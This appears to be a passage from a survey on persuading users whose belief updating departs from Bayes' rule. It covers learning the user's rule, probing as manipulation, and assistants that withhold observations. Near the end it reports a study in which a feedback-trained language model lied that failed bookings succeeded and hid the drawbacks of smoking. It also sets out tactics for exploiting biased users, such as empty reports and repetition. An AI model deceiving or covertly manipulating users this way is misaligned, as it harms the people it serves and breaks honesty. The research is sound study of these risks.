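In *Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues let an adversary choose each round's user from a known list of types. The types differ in what they want, but all update correctly. A linear user behaves like a Bayesian with different payoffs, so the list could also represent different alphas. The discloser is compared with the best single policy for the whole sequence, which is an easier standard than the best policy for each user. Even so, regret grows as the square root of T if the discloser sees each user's type afterwards, and as T to the power 4/5 if it sees only the user's action. Castiglioni and colleagues also prove that learning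 this well requires an impractical amount of computing as the number of types, actions and possibilities grows, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Bernasconi and colleagues later found the best possible rates for this setting.

Users may also have information that the discloser can't see. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) gives the example of shoppers who consult a review site before they buy. The platform doesn't know what they read there and has to infer it from what they do. Regret grows no faster than about T to the power 3/4, but the method works only for two actions, and the final step of computing the policy takes exponential time.

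The table compares how fast regret can grow under these guarantees. The guarantees leave out constants, so they don't show which discloser would lose more over a given number of rounds.

| What the discloser has to learn | Source | Growth of regret | Increase from 1,000 to 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed alpha | Pan and colleagues | log log T | about 1.3 times |
| A fixed prior, any number of actions | Li and Lin | log T | 2 times |
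| A fixed prior, with users who may mislead | Li and Lin | (log T)² | 4 times |
| Types that change, seen afterwards | Castiglioni and colleagues | T^(1/2) | 32 times |
| A user's private source of information | Vurankaya and Topcu | T^(3/4) | 178 times |
| Types that change, never seen | Castiglioni and colleagues | T^(4/5) | 251 times |

A single fixed number is easy to learn because each clear response permanently rules out part of the range. Learning is much harder when the user changes over time or has other sources of information, and both are probably true of most real users. The log log T result is therefore closer to a best case than to what we should expect in practice.

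### Careless responses and hidden information

All of Pan and colleagues' guarantees assume that the user follows the linear rule, never makes a mistake and never changes. They mention assistants built on language models as possible disclosers, but their simulation uses an artificial user who meets these assumptions exactly, so it isn't evidence that an assistant could work out a real person's updating rule from a conversation.

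Binary search permanently discards half the interval after each response, so one careless response can exclude the true alpha for good. Suppose the user in the example is distracted and declines the second probe, which they would normally act on. The search continues between 0.467 and 0.600, the user acts on everything from then on, and the discloser ends up using stronger evidence than it needs, so the user acts 30% of the time instead of 33%. Now suppose the user instead acts on the first probe by mistake. The search continues between 0.733 and 1, the user declines everything from then on, and the discloser settles on evidence that the user never acts on. The loss per round is ten times as large as with the other mistake.

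In both cases, a long run of identical responses occurs as the estimate approaches an old boundary. A search without mistakes can produce the same pattern if the true alpha is near a boundary. The discloser can check which has happened by repeating the probe that created the boundary.

The policy could also repeat every probe and use the majority response. If the user responds wrongly 10% of the time, a search with ten probes has a 65% chance of including at least one error. Taking the majority of five responses to each probe reduces this to 8%, but makes the search take five times as long. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because people probably make the most mistakes when they are nearly indifferent, and the search tries to choose probes that make them so.

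A more cautious policy keeps a probability for each value of alpha instead of discarding values. With a 10% error rate, a single response shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the values that predicted it, and later responses can correct for an erroneous one. Pan and colleagues leave open how low regret can be when responses are noisy.

A user with private information can look careless, because she responds differently to identical reports. The discloser can tell the two apart if it later learns whether the claim was true. Suppose a report raises the probability of fraud to 0.50, and a Bayesian merchant then phones the customer. The call sounds suspicious for 80% of fraudulent orders and 20% of genuine ones, and she holds an order only after a suspicious call. A careless merchant who saw only the report would hold fraudulent and genuine orders equally often. Vurankaya and Topcu's method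 uses this difference. It estimates how often the user acts in each true state, then infers what the private source reveals from the jumps in those rates as the evidence gets stronger.

### The wrong family of rules

Assuming the wrong family of rules does little harm if the prior and cutoff never change. The search will still find how much evidence the user needs, as long as stronger evidence never makes them less willing to act. The wrong assumption causes problems when the discloser uses the estimated alpha to predict a decision with a different prior or cutoff.

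In the running example, a Grether user with c equal to 1 and a beta of about 0.68 responds exactly like a linear user with an alpha of 0.7. Suppose both face a more serious decision with a cutoff of 0.90. Proof would raise the linear user's belief only to 0.775, so no evidence could persuade them. But the Grether user would act on any evidence that raises the true probability to at least 0.98, including proof. A discloser who assumes the linear rule would see no point in sending such evidence, and so would never see the response that contradicts that assumption.

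The discloser can look for this mistake by estimating alpha separately for cases with different priors, stakes or strengths of evidence. If the estimates differ by more than noise would explain, the linear rule is wrong. The discloser should also occasionally send a report that it expects to have no effect, as long as the report wouldn't harm the user if they did respond.

Much of Chen and colleagues' analysis doesn't depend on the linear rule. They consider any family of rules that runs from full Bayesian updating to no updating, as long as it meets one condition. If increasing a user's bias makes them switch back to the default, increasing it further never makes them switch away again. For a true-or-false claim, Grether's rule with c equal to 1 and beta between 0 and 1 is one such family. Repeating one scheme is still the best way to run a single test, and the three cases still apply. But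 the linear program no longer works, so the discloser needs another way to find the best reports.

### Drift and uninformative responses

A user's alpha may also change after the discloser has settled on a policy. Suppose the discloser has correctly learned that alpha is 0.7 and now uses check A. If alpha falls to 0.65, the user ignores the next positive and every one after it, so the change is obvious within a few rounds. If alpha rises to 0.9, the user keeps acting on every positive as before. A persuading discloser could now get them to act 39% of the time instead of 33%, but it would discover this only by occasionally trying weaker evidence.

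Pan and colleagues' methods stop learning and commit to a policy once the interval is narrow enough. A discloser who expects the user's update rule to drift could instead repeat a threshold test on each side of the estimate from time to time and give less weight to old responses. Drift is especially likely if the user is still learning what the discloser's reports mean, a situation that Lin and Chen study in *Persuading a Learning Agent* (2024).

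In other cases the discloser keeps getting responses but learns nothing more from them. With only checks A and B to report, it can tell whether a user's alpha is below 0.467, between 0.467 and 0.7, or above 0.7, but more rounds won't narrow the range further. Knowing the range is enough for a discloser that wants to serve the user and will only ever have these two checks. One threshold test with check A determines which check to use, and the user loses 0.12 in total on average if alpha is 0.55. But the range isn't enough to predict how the user would respond to a new check.

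When this failure occurs, the set of plausible rules stops shrinking even though responses keep coming in. Before sending a report, the discloser can anticipate the failure by working out which response each rule in the set predicts. If all the rules predict the same response, the discloser will learn nothing from the report. Giving the user a third option or asking for their belief would reveal more.

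Informative responses may also be very rare. The running example assumes that a quarter of orders are fraudulent. If only 1% were, testing an alpha of 0.7 would take 85 orders on average, and a search with ten probes would take roughly 850. A small merchant's updating rule could easily change before the search finished.

### Users who mislead the discloser

Users who know that the discloser is learning may have a reason to mislead it. Suppose a Bayesian user faces a persuading discloser. Once the discloser knows that alpha is 1, it will raise the true probability only to 0.60, where acting is worth nothing to the user. If the user declines until the discloser believes that only proof will work, they get full disclosure, which is worth 0.10 a round. They lose little by declining in the meantime, because persuasive evidence tends to leave them close to indifferent between acting and declining.

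Li and Lin's *Learning to Design Information* uses the example of a company that sells access to a language model and charges per token. The company wants customers to proceed with their requests even when it has little confidence that the model can handle them. It doesn't know how likely a customer thinks success is, and the customer may act deceptively to get more honest signals from the company later.

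Their solution is to delay the effect of each response. The discloser records what the user does the first time the informative report appears, then waits a set number of rounds before updating its policy, ignoring everything the user does in them. This works because the users in the model care less about later rounds. If a user values each round at 90% of the one before, and no round can be worth more than 1, misleading a discloser who updates at once could gain them up to 9. With a delay of 50 rounds, the most they could gain is about 0.05. They would therefore mislead the discloser only when they lose less than that by doing so, which happens only when they are nearly indifferent, so the resulting error in the estimate is small. However, the delay slows learning. The discloser needs about log T tests, and the delay after each also has to grow with log T, so regret grows as the square of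 log T.

No delay is long enough if the user cares equally about every future round. Li and Lin prove that for any method the discloser uses, there is a case in which such a user makes the discloser lose at least one action in every 16 rounds on average, for as long as the interaction lasts. The user can imitate any other type, and so can choose whichever type gets the best treatment.

These results are about unknown priors, but the delay makes future rewards less valuable whatever the discloser is trying to learn, so it seems likely to help with an unknown alpha too, although Li and Lin don't prove this. The rounds that the discloser ignores could also help reveal deception, because the user in this model knows which responses count and has no reason to pretend in the others. A user who declines a report when their response counts, then acts on the same report soon afterwards when it doesn't,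 is probably trying to influence what the discloser learns.

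## Who gains when the discloser knows the rule

Users can be worse off when a discloser trying to persuade them knows how they update their beliefs, so they have a reason to mislead it. How much they lose depends on what the discloser would have shared without that knowledge, and some users are better off when the discloser has it.

### A persuading discloser who learns alpha

The claim from the two-check example has a prior of 0.25 and a cutoff of 0.60. Here, the user has an alpha of 0.7, and the discloser can choose any evidence about the claim and earns a fee whenever the user acts.

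Before it learns anything, the discloser has to allow for every alpha from 0.467 upwards. A user at the bottom of that range acts only on proof, so full disclosure has the best worst case. The user then acts on the 25% of claims that are true and gains 0.10 on average. Once the discloser knows that alpha is 0.7, it can weaken the evidence until a positive report raises the actual probability that the claim is true to only 0.75. The user then acts a third of the time and gains 0.05 on average. They still act on every true claim, but they also act on a false one in one case out of twelve and lose 0.60 each time.

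Whenever the user acts on every true claim, their average gain is

0.25 − 0.60 × probability of acting

so each extra percentage point that the discloser wins costs the user 0.006. Here is what happens to users with different alphas when the discloser knows alpha.

| User's alpha | True probability after a positive | How often the user acts | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.467 | 1.00 | 25% | 0.10 |
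| 0.55 | 0.89 | 28% | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 33% | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 42% | 0 |

Bayesian users update best but gain nothing, because they respond to weak evidence and the discloser gives them evidence that is just good enough to make them indifferent. Sluggish users do better because they ignore weak evidence, so the discloser has to provide stronger evidence. But users whose responsiveness is below 0.467 won't act even on proof, so they gain nothing either.

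A discloser that serves the user and could reveal whether the claim is true would do so for all these users, so it gains nothing from learning how they update. *Inform and persuade* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a benevolent expert who advises someone with biases. Better information can harm that person, but full disclosure is still optimal.

That can't be true of every biased user, though. The patient in the earlier example might be healthy, mildly ill or severely ill. If their alpha is 0.5, they do better with a vague report that they are ill than with full disclosure. If their alpha is 0.3, the vague report makes treatment look worth −0.14, so they refuse it, but proof of severe illness still persuades them. Full disclosure is then worth 0.40 and the vague report is worth nothing. A doctor who wants what is best for the patient would therefore want to know alpha, even though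 she could reveal everything.

### When the user benefits too

Full disclosure sets a high standard of comparison, because few disclosers who want to persuade would choose it. Suppose instead that the discloser knows only that alpha is between 0.5 and 1, and minimises its largest regret with the earlier policy of mixing evidence of many strengths. A user with an alpha of 0.7 then acts 21% of the time and gains 0.067. They still lose if the discloser learns their alpha, but only by 0.017. A user with an alpha of 0.5 gains 0.050 under the mixed policy, because most of the evidence is too weak to move them, but would gain 0.092 if the discloser knew their alpha.

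Pan and colleagues confirm that persuasion, like any other report, leaves a linear user with an alpha of at most 1 no worse off on average than silence would. But silence is a low standard, and the Bayesian user in the table does no better than with silence.

They also compare a discloser who knows alpha with one who wrongly assumes that the user is Bayesian, and find that either one can be better for the user. In their example, the user has three options, which we can think of as investing nothing, a little or a lot in a project with a prior probability of success of 0.10. A small investment gains 4 if the project succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. A large one gains 54 or loses 51. The user invests a little once their belief in success reaches 0.20, and a lot once it reaches 0.50. The discloser earns 2 from a small investment and 10 from a large one.

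A discloser who thinks the user is Bayesian aims for the large investment, with a favourable report that raises the true probability to 0.50.

| User's alpha | Discloser | True probability after a favourable report | How often it comes | User's belief | User's average gain | Discloser's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | assumes alpha is 1 | 0.50 | 1/5 | 0.18, invests nothing | 0 | 0 |
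| 0.2 | knows alpha | 0.60 | 1/6 | 0.20, invests a little | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | assumes alpha is 1 | 0.50 | 1/5 | 0.23, invests a little | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1/3 | knows alpha | 0.40 | 1/4 | 0.20, invests a little | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Neither user would invest a lot even if shown proof, which would raise their beliefs to only 0.28 and 0.40, so a discloser who knows alpha aims for the small investment. For the user with an alpha of 0.2, the discloser strengthens evidence that was too weak to be useful, and both sides gain. The user with an alpha of 1/3 was already investing on evidence that was stronger than necessary. Once the discloser knows this, it weakens the evidence and the user loses.

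Full disclosure would be worth 0.40 to either user, though. Knowing alpha helped the first user only because it corrected the discloser's mistake.

A discloser who wants to persuade the user and knows their updating rule can serve them better than full disclosure. De Clippel and Zhang analyse a firm selling a product to a buyer who doesn't know how well it would suit them. The firm's best policy is to reveal only whether the match quality is above some threshold. Suppose match quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer's alternative is worth 0.60. The buyer should buy only if match quality is above 0.60, which would gain them 0.08 on average.

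If the buyer is Bayesian, the firm sets the threshold at 0.20. The average match above that threshold is 0.60, so the buyer buys 80% of the time and gains nothing. If the buyer's alpha is 1/3, the firm has to raise the average to 0.80 by setting the threshold at 0.60. The buyer now buys exactly when they should. Under full disclosure, the same buyer would underreact to news of a good match, buy only when it was above 0.80, and gain 0.06, while the firm would lose half its sales. Reporting only whether the match is above 0.60 works better because the excellent matches raise the average enough to persuade the buyer to accept the good ones.

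In this example, the buyer does better under persuasion by a firm that knows alpha than under full disclosure when alpha is between 0.2 and about 0.43. That range is well below the average of roughly 0.85 for strong evidence in the card experiments. At 0.85, the firm would set the threshold at about 0.24, and the buyer would gain about 0.01, compared with 0.08 from full disclosure. If the experiments are a good guide, most buyers would therefore prefer full disclosure.

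Bervoets, Faure and Renou cite De Clippel and Zhang for the point that people who depart from Bayes' rule can get more information from a sender. They argue that some departures can even outperform Bayes' rule in learning problems where nobody is trying to persuade the learner.

### What a known rule lets the discloser do

De Clippel and Zhang give a general method for finding the best single disclosure to a user with a known rule. It works for any rule with systematic distortion:

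1. For each possible true probability, work out what the user would believe and do, and what that is worth to the discloser.
2. Plot this value against the true probability.
3. Stretch a string over the top of the plot. Its height at the prior is the most that the discloser can get.

In the running example with an alpha of 0.7, the plot stays at 0 until the true probability reaches 0.75, then jumps to 1. The string rises in a straight line from a height of 0 at probability 0 to a height of 1 at probability 0.75. Its height at the prior of 0.25 is 1/3, which is how often the user acts. The two ends of this line give the two reports to use, one that disproves the claim and one that raises its probability to 0.75. A discloser who is unsure of the rule can average the plots for the different rules before stretching the string.

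The method also shows that a persuading discloser who cares only about a linear user's actions does at least as well in every problem when the user's alpha is higher. But a discloser who also cares whether the claim is true can prefer a user with some bias.

In De Clippel and Zhang's example, an employee, Abe, gathers evidence on whether his manager should pursue a new venture. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad, and if Abe runs it, he gains 1 if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad. But the manager will pick his colleague Bob to run it if her belief that it is good rises above 0.80. With a Bayesian manager, Abe stops at evidence that makes the true probability 0.80, and gains 0.25 on average. If her alpha is 0.9, he can raise the true probability to 0.83 without losing the job to Bob, and gains 0.30 on average. Their interests coincide whenever she picks Abe, so her bias helps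 both of them.

De Clippel and Zhang prove that no two different rules can be ranked the same way across all persuasion problems if each rule maps different Bayesian posteriors to different beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) concludes from this that no single assumption about how people distort evidence gives the best strategy in every setting. A discloser therefore can't just assume a convenient rule instead of learning the user's actual one.

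For some updating rules, a discloser who knows the rule can leave the user worse off than if it had disclosed nothing. If the user in the running example overreacts with an alpha of 1.5, the discloser needs to raise the true probability to only 0.48 to get the user to act. The user then acts 52% of the time and loses 0.06 on average. A Grether user with base-rate neglect (c of 0.5 and beta of 1) acts at a true probability of 0.46 and loses 0.07 on average.

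A discloser who can send several reports before the user acts can do even more damage. Kobayashi shows this with the prosecutor and a judge who neglects base rates. Even an empty report moves her belief towards 0.50, so the prosecutor can send one first and then persuade her with weaker evidence than he would otherwise need.

The same trick works on the user with a c of 0.5:

| Reports | Belief before the real evidence | True probability when the user acts | How often the user acts | User's average gain |
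|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real evidence only | 0.25 | 0.46 | 54% | −0.07 |
| One empty report, then evidence | 0.37 | 0.40 | 63% | −0.13 |
| Many empty reports, then evidence | nearly 0.50 | nearly 0.33 | nearly 75% | nearly −0.20 |

These numbers describe a user who follows Grether's rule exactly. A real user might notice that a report was empty and ignore it, and the discloser would then gain nothing from sending it. But the discloser could probably get a similar effect by sending facts that are true and sound relevant but have almost no bearing on the claim.

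Kobayashi also identifies when timing doesn't matter. If proof always convinces the user, whatever their prior, then under some mild conditions the rules for which sequences of reports never change what the discloser can achieve are exactly the divisible ones. A rule is divisible if the user ends up with the same belief whether they process two pieces of evidence together or one after the other. Grether's rule is divisible if c is 1, whatever beta is. A discloser who knows that a user neglects base rates can therefore exploit the order of its reports, but one who knows only that the user over- or underreacts to evidence in Grether's sense can't.

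Linear users with an alpha below 1 don't meet Kobayashi's condition about proof, but he shows separately that sequences still help the discloser in some problems with these users. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* finds that sequences help in many of the standard problems. They help because repeating the same news eventually brings the user's belief to the Bayesian posterior.

Repetition removes the protection that a low alpha gives. Suppose each report moves the belief of the user with an alpha of 0.7 by 70% of the remaining distance to the true probability. If the true probability is 0.61, their belief just passes 0.60 after three reports, and they act. The discloser can then get them to act 41% of the time, and the user's average gain falls from 0.05 to 0.004, almost as low as a Bayesian's.

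### What tailoring achieves in experiments

All these results assume that the discloser knows the rule exactly. Experiments on persuasion have tested the looser idea that it helps to tailor a message to someone's traits or opinions.

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) studied what political campaigns gain by choosing different messages for different people. MIT Sloan reported that targeting on a single attribute gave some advantage, but combining several, such as ideology, age and moral values, added nothing more. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works".

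This suggests that the first thing a persuader learns about someone may be worth much more than the next few. It doesn't show how valuable it is to know someone's updating rule. Two voters of the same age and ideology can have very different alphas, but targeting on those attributes would treat them identically.

Conversations give a persuader more chance to adapt. Several studies, including Salvi and colleagues' 2025 experiments with GPT-4, suggested that chatbots could match or beat ordinary people at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots against experts in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten UK policy positions, discussed it with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and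 rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

The AI systems were told to provide information, because *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, had found this to be the most effective strategy for changing attitudes. They weren't told to tailor their arguments to each person's profile.

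The AI systems beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The experiments didn't compare the AI with and without personalisation, so they can't measure its effect directly. But two results suggest that adapting to the listener mattered less than providing more information.

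The first comes from an attempt to help the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of them a coaching tool that showed how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said instead. The debaters were learning from responses, but about audiences in general rather than one person's rule. After two four-hour sessions, their effect rose by 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). When the researchers instead limited the AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

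The limit cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This correlation covers only 13 group averages, so it doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

Second, the human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so this isn't a controlled test of tailoring either.

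Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, more claims may raise the chance that a person hears the argument they find most convincing, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the second explanation is right, a discloser with enough room can share many facts instead of learning which one a user responds to. If the third is right, the linear rule and Grether's rule omit something people respond to, since both depend only on what the evidence implies.

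Persuading people this way doesn't necessarily inform them. The number of accurate claims predicted the persuasive effect less well than the total number of claims did, and participants' belief that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the number of inaccurate claims. A discloser who shares only true facts might therefore see a smaller effect from adding more.

The fourth experiment measured an action instead of an opinion. After talking to an AI system or one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by 7 pence. The AI was again given the same instructions for every participant, which were to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

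The effects on attitudes mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

None of these experiments estimated a person's alpha, c or beta and then chose facts to suit it. They also didn't measure whether people benefited. Someone who agrees more strongly with a policy or gives away part of a bonus may be better or worse off by their own standards. A direct test would estimate each participant's rule from one set of decisions, then randomly assign them either facts chosen for that rule or facts chosen by a fixed policy, and score their next decisions by how things turned out for them.

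## How probing can manipulate, and how to limit it

People who volunteer for an experiment like that know that someone is studying their responses. But a merchant who gets a fraud warning assumes that the marketplace sent it because the order looked risky. If the marketplace chose the warning partly to see how she would respond, it used her decision for its own research. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how the probe affects her and on how we define manipulation, which philosophers still disagree about.

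### What counts as manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four features that a definition might require:

- The system has an incentive to change the person, because doing so raises its reward in training.
- It acts on that incentive systematically, which they call intent.
- The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them.
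- The person ends up worse off.

They think the third feature, covertness, is probably necessary. They consider influence that someone knows about to be persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* similarly defines online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, disagrees. In one of his examples, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She sees exactly what he is doing, but she still feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk concludes that manipulation is careless influence, which needn't be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that, in his view, a manipulator disregards whether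 the method shows the other person any real reason to do what the manipulator wants.

People also dispute the requirement of harm. According to the encyclopedia, they argue about whether a nudge is wrongfully manipulative even when everyone agrees that it helps.

Sharing only true facts doesn't rule out manipulation either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real, recent plane crashes to stop you from boarding a flight. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts manipulation with persuasion through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate. You can evaluate the crash stories, but you would need to know how many flights landed safely to do it well.

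Intent to change the user is an awkward test for manipulation by probes, because a discloser chooses a probe for what the response will reveal, and any change in the user may be a side effect. Under that test, a discloser could hold back a decisive fact out of curiosity and not count as manipulating. Klenk's account covers this case. A reasonable working definition is therefore that a probe is manipulative if it changes what the user believes, wants or does in a way the user doesn't know about or hasn't accepted, and the discloser either seeks that change or doesn't care whether it serves the user. Harm makes the manipulation worse but isn't required. The definition doesn't specify how much the user has to know, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify this for every context.

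The marketplace has to send some warnings, and every warning influences merchants, but that doesn't by itself justify a probe. People defend nudges with the same argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A passenger on a crowded subway car is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door so that she misses her interview.

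The reply does work against the most extreme view, which counts all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that this view would condemn a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. But the reply doesn't excuse probes, because a simple test separates the influence a discloser can't avoid from the influence it adds. The test compares what the discloser shared with what it would have shared if it couldn't see the response. If the two are the same, learning from the response adds no further influence at that point. If they differ, the discloser chose the difference to gain information and has to justify it.

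### Withholding facts to learn from the response

Suppose any plausible merchant would act on check B, but the marketplace reports check A for a while to find out whether a merchant's alpha is above 0.7. If her alpha is 0.55, she ignores every positive result and ships the orders, three-quarters of which are fraudulent. She doesn't know that the marketplace could have reported B, which was the better check for her.

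This can happen even when the marketplace shares the merchant's interests. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that shared interests aren't enough to prevent it. In the paper's model, a user and an AI assistant have the same goals, but only the user knows them, and each may see only part of the situation. The assistant interferes with observations if it takes an action that leaves the user with less information, in Blackwell's sense, when another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff.

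They prove that the best strategies sometimes require interference, and identify three reasons for it.

The first is that the assistant knows something it can't say. For example, a user wants to install one of ten versions of a program and can see which are available, but only the assistant can see which are compatible with her other software. If the assistant can only remove versions from her list, it should remove the incompatible ones. A user who knows the assistant does this learns more from the shorter list than from the full one.

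The second reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user makes fewer mistakes when one option is much better than the other. She has to choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. Her average payoff is 3.86 with a manual that gives the exact values and 3.93 with a summary that says only which setting is better. When she learns that the better setting is worth only 1, the choice seems less important and she gets it wrong more often.

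The third reason is to learn what the user wants, which makes it a probe. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers for a job, both built for ordinary processors (CPUs), one from Intel and one from AMD. She slightly prefers one brand, but she cares much more about whether a computer is built for CPUs or for graphics chips (GPUs). The assistant knows neither preference, and will later have to choose between a CPU computer and a GPU computer for her. If it describes the two computers accurately, she picks her favourite brand, and it learns nothing about whether she prefers CPUs or GPUs. If it makes one of them look like a GPU computer, it can learn that preference from her choice.

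In Emmons and colleagues' version, her favourite is worth 1 now and 10 later. If she is equally likely to have either preference in each case, the average payoffs are as follows.

| What the assistant shows | Payoff now | Payoff from the later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true descriptions | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One computer disguised as a GPU computer | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The disguise makes her pick a brand blindly, so she loses half the value of the present choice, but she gains half the value of the later one. An assistant that maximizes only her total payoff would therefore use the disguise whenever the later choice is worth even slightly more than the present one.

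Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, every optimal solution requires either that the assistant interferes or that the user ignores her immediate preference in order to send a signal. In the computer example, she might choose Intel to mean "I prefer GPUs", but this would work only if she and the assistant had agreed on the code. Letting the assistant send messages to the user doesn't help, because she is the one with the information. But if both can send messages, there is always an optimal solution in which she follows her immediate preference and the assistant hides nothing.

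This theorem is a strong argument for asking instead of disguising, but it assumes that messages take no time or effort and that both sides understand them. Emmons and colleagues consider assistants that make many decisions, where asking every time would be a nuisance.

An assistant that calls a CPU computer a GPU computer is saying something false. A discloser who shares only true facts can't do that, but can have a similar effect by leaving some out. For example, a doctor might describe surgery and physiotherapy but not the tablets that most patients choose. The doctor would learn more about how the patient weighs pain against risk, but the patient would decide without knowing about the tablets.

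Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. In the computer example, she would know that a computer labelled as a GPU computer might not be one. She would still have reason to choose the label she prefers, because it is sometimes right and she has no other information when it is wrong. The assistant could therefore announce its policy in advance and learn just as much from the probe.

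### When asking changes the user

Some psychology experiments suggest that asking users questions can change how they weigh later evidence, so it may not be a harmless alternative. In *Decisions Reduce Sensitivity to Subsequent Information* (2015), Bronfman and colleagues found that people who made a choice partway through a stream of evidence, numerical in one experiment and visual in another, gave less weight to the evidence that followed. In *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence* (2018), Talluri and colleagues found a more selective effect, in which people gave more weight to later evidence that agreed with their choice than to evidence against it. Both studies used simple laboratory tasks, so the effect on a merchant who takes a day to think about an order could be much smaller.

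If the first pattern carries over, asking lowers alpha. Suppose a merchant's alpha is normally 0.8 but falls to 0.65 when the marketplace first asks whether she plans to ship. A positive on check A would normally bring her belief to 0.65, and she would hold the order. After the question, it brings her belief to only 0.575, and she ships. The marketplace concludes that her alpha is below 0.7, not realizing that its question lowered it, and switches to check B. This is the right choice while it keeps asking, but once it stops, check A would serve her slightly better.

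The second pattern would be worse for a merchant who says she plans to ship, because she would then discount evidence like the warning that follows.

Questions can also change behaviour directly. In a marketing study, *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (1993), Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein found that asking people whether they intended to buy a car or a computer made them more likely to buy one. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system has changed them may lead them to say yes, since people tend to agree with what a question suggests.

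Repeated questions might also change how people update. Participants in Augenblick and colleagues' study stated a belief in every round, and they changed how they weighed evidence with practice. The data can't separate the effect of answering questions from that of seeing more cards, but either would matter to a discloser who asks for beliefs often.

A discloser with many users can easily measure the effect of its questions. If the marketplace asks a random half of its merchants for their beliefs and sends the same warnings to all of them, any difference in what the two groups do comes from the asking. A discloser with only one user can't make this comparison.

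### Systems that gain by changing the user

In both problems so far, the change in the user is a by-product, but the system's reward can also favour such a change. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system can have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged.

A discloser can have the same incentive. Suppose its reward in the two-check example depends only on predicting what the user will do, and it doesn't know whether their alpha is 0.8 or 0.55. If it reports check A and the result is positive, its prediction may be wrong. If it reports nothing, the user never acts, so every prediction is correct. Reporting B would make the user just as predictable and serve them better, but it would earn the discloser no more reward than reporting nothing.

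Over a longer period, a system can gain by changing the user's tastes or habits as well as their information. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram adapted from Evans and Kasirzadeh, in which a recommender picks a post each day based on the user's current state. Each post affects the user's state the next day, which affects the recommender's reward from the next post. A recommender that maximises its total reward over many days therefore has an incentive to choose posts that make the user easier to please. The system may not act on this incentive, and with limited data it may never discover how.

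Evidence from real platforms is suggestive but not conclusive. Carroll and colleagues cite research in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences. They also note that companies have had to rank angry posts and clickbait lower, as one would expect if the algorithms had learned to promote them. But social networks and the supply of such posts could explain much of this pattern, and outside researchers rarely get enough access to find out.

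A persuading discloser would like to change the user's updating rule. If it knows alpha, it can get a Bayesian to act more often than a user with an alpha of 0.7, so it gains by raising alpha from 0.7 to 1, even though this makes the user better at updating. It could do this by sending strong, easily checked reports until the user trusts it, and then weakening them. Each report would be accurate, and the early ones would be better than those the user would otherwise get.

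The clearest experimental evidence of systems singling out susceptible people comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It behaved well in almost every case before training. Within a few rounds of training, it was doing the following:

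- When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
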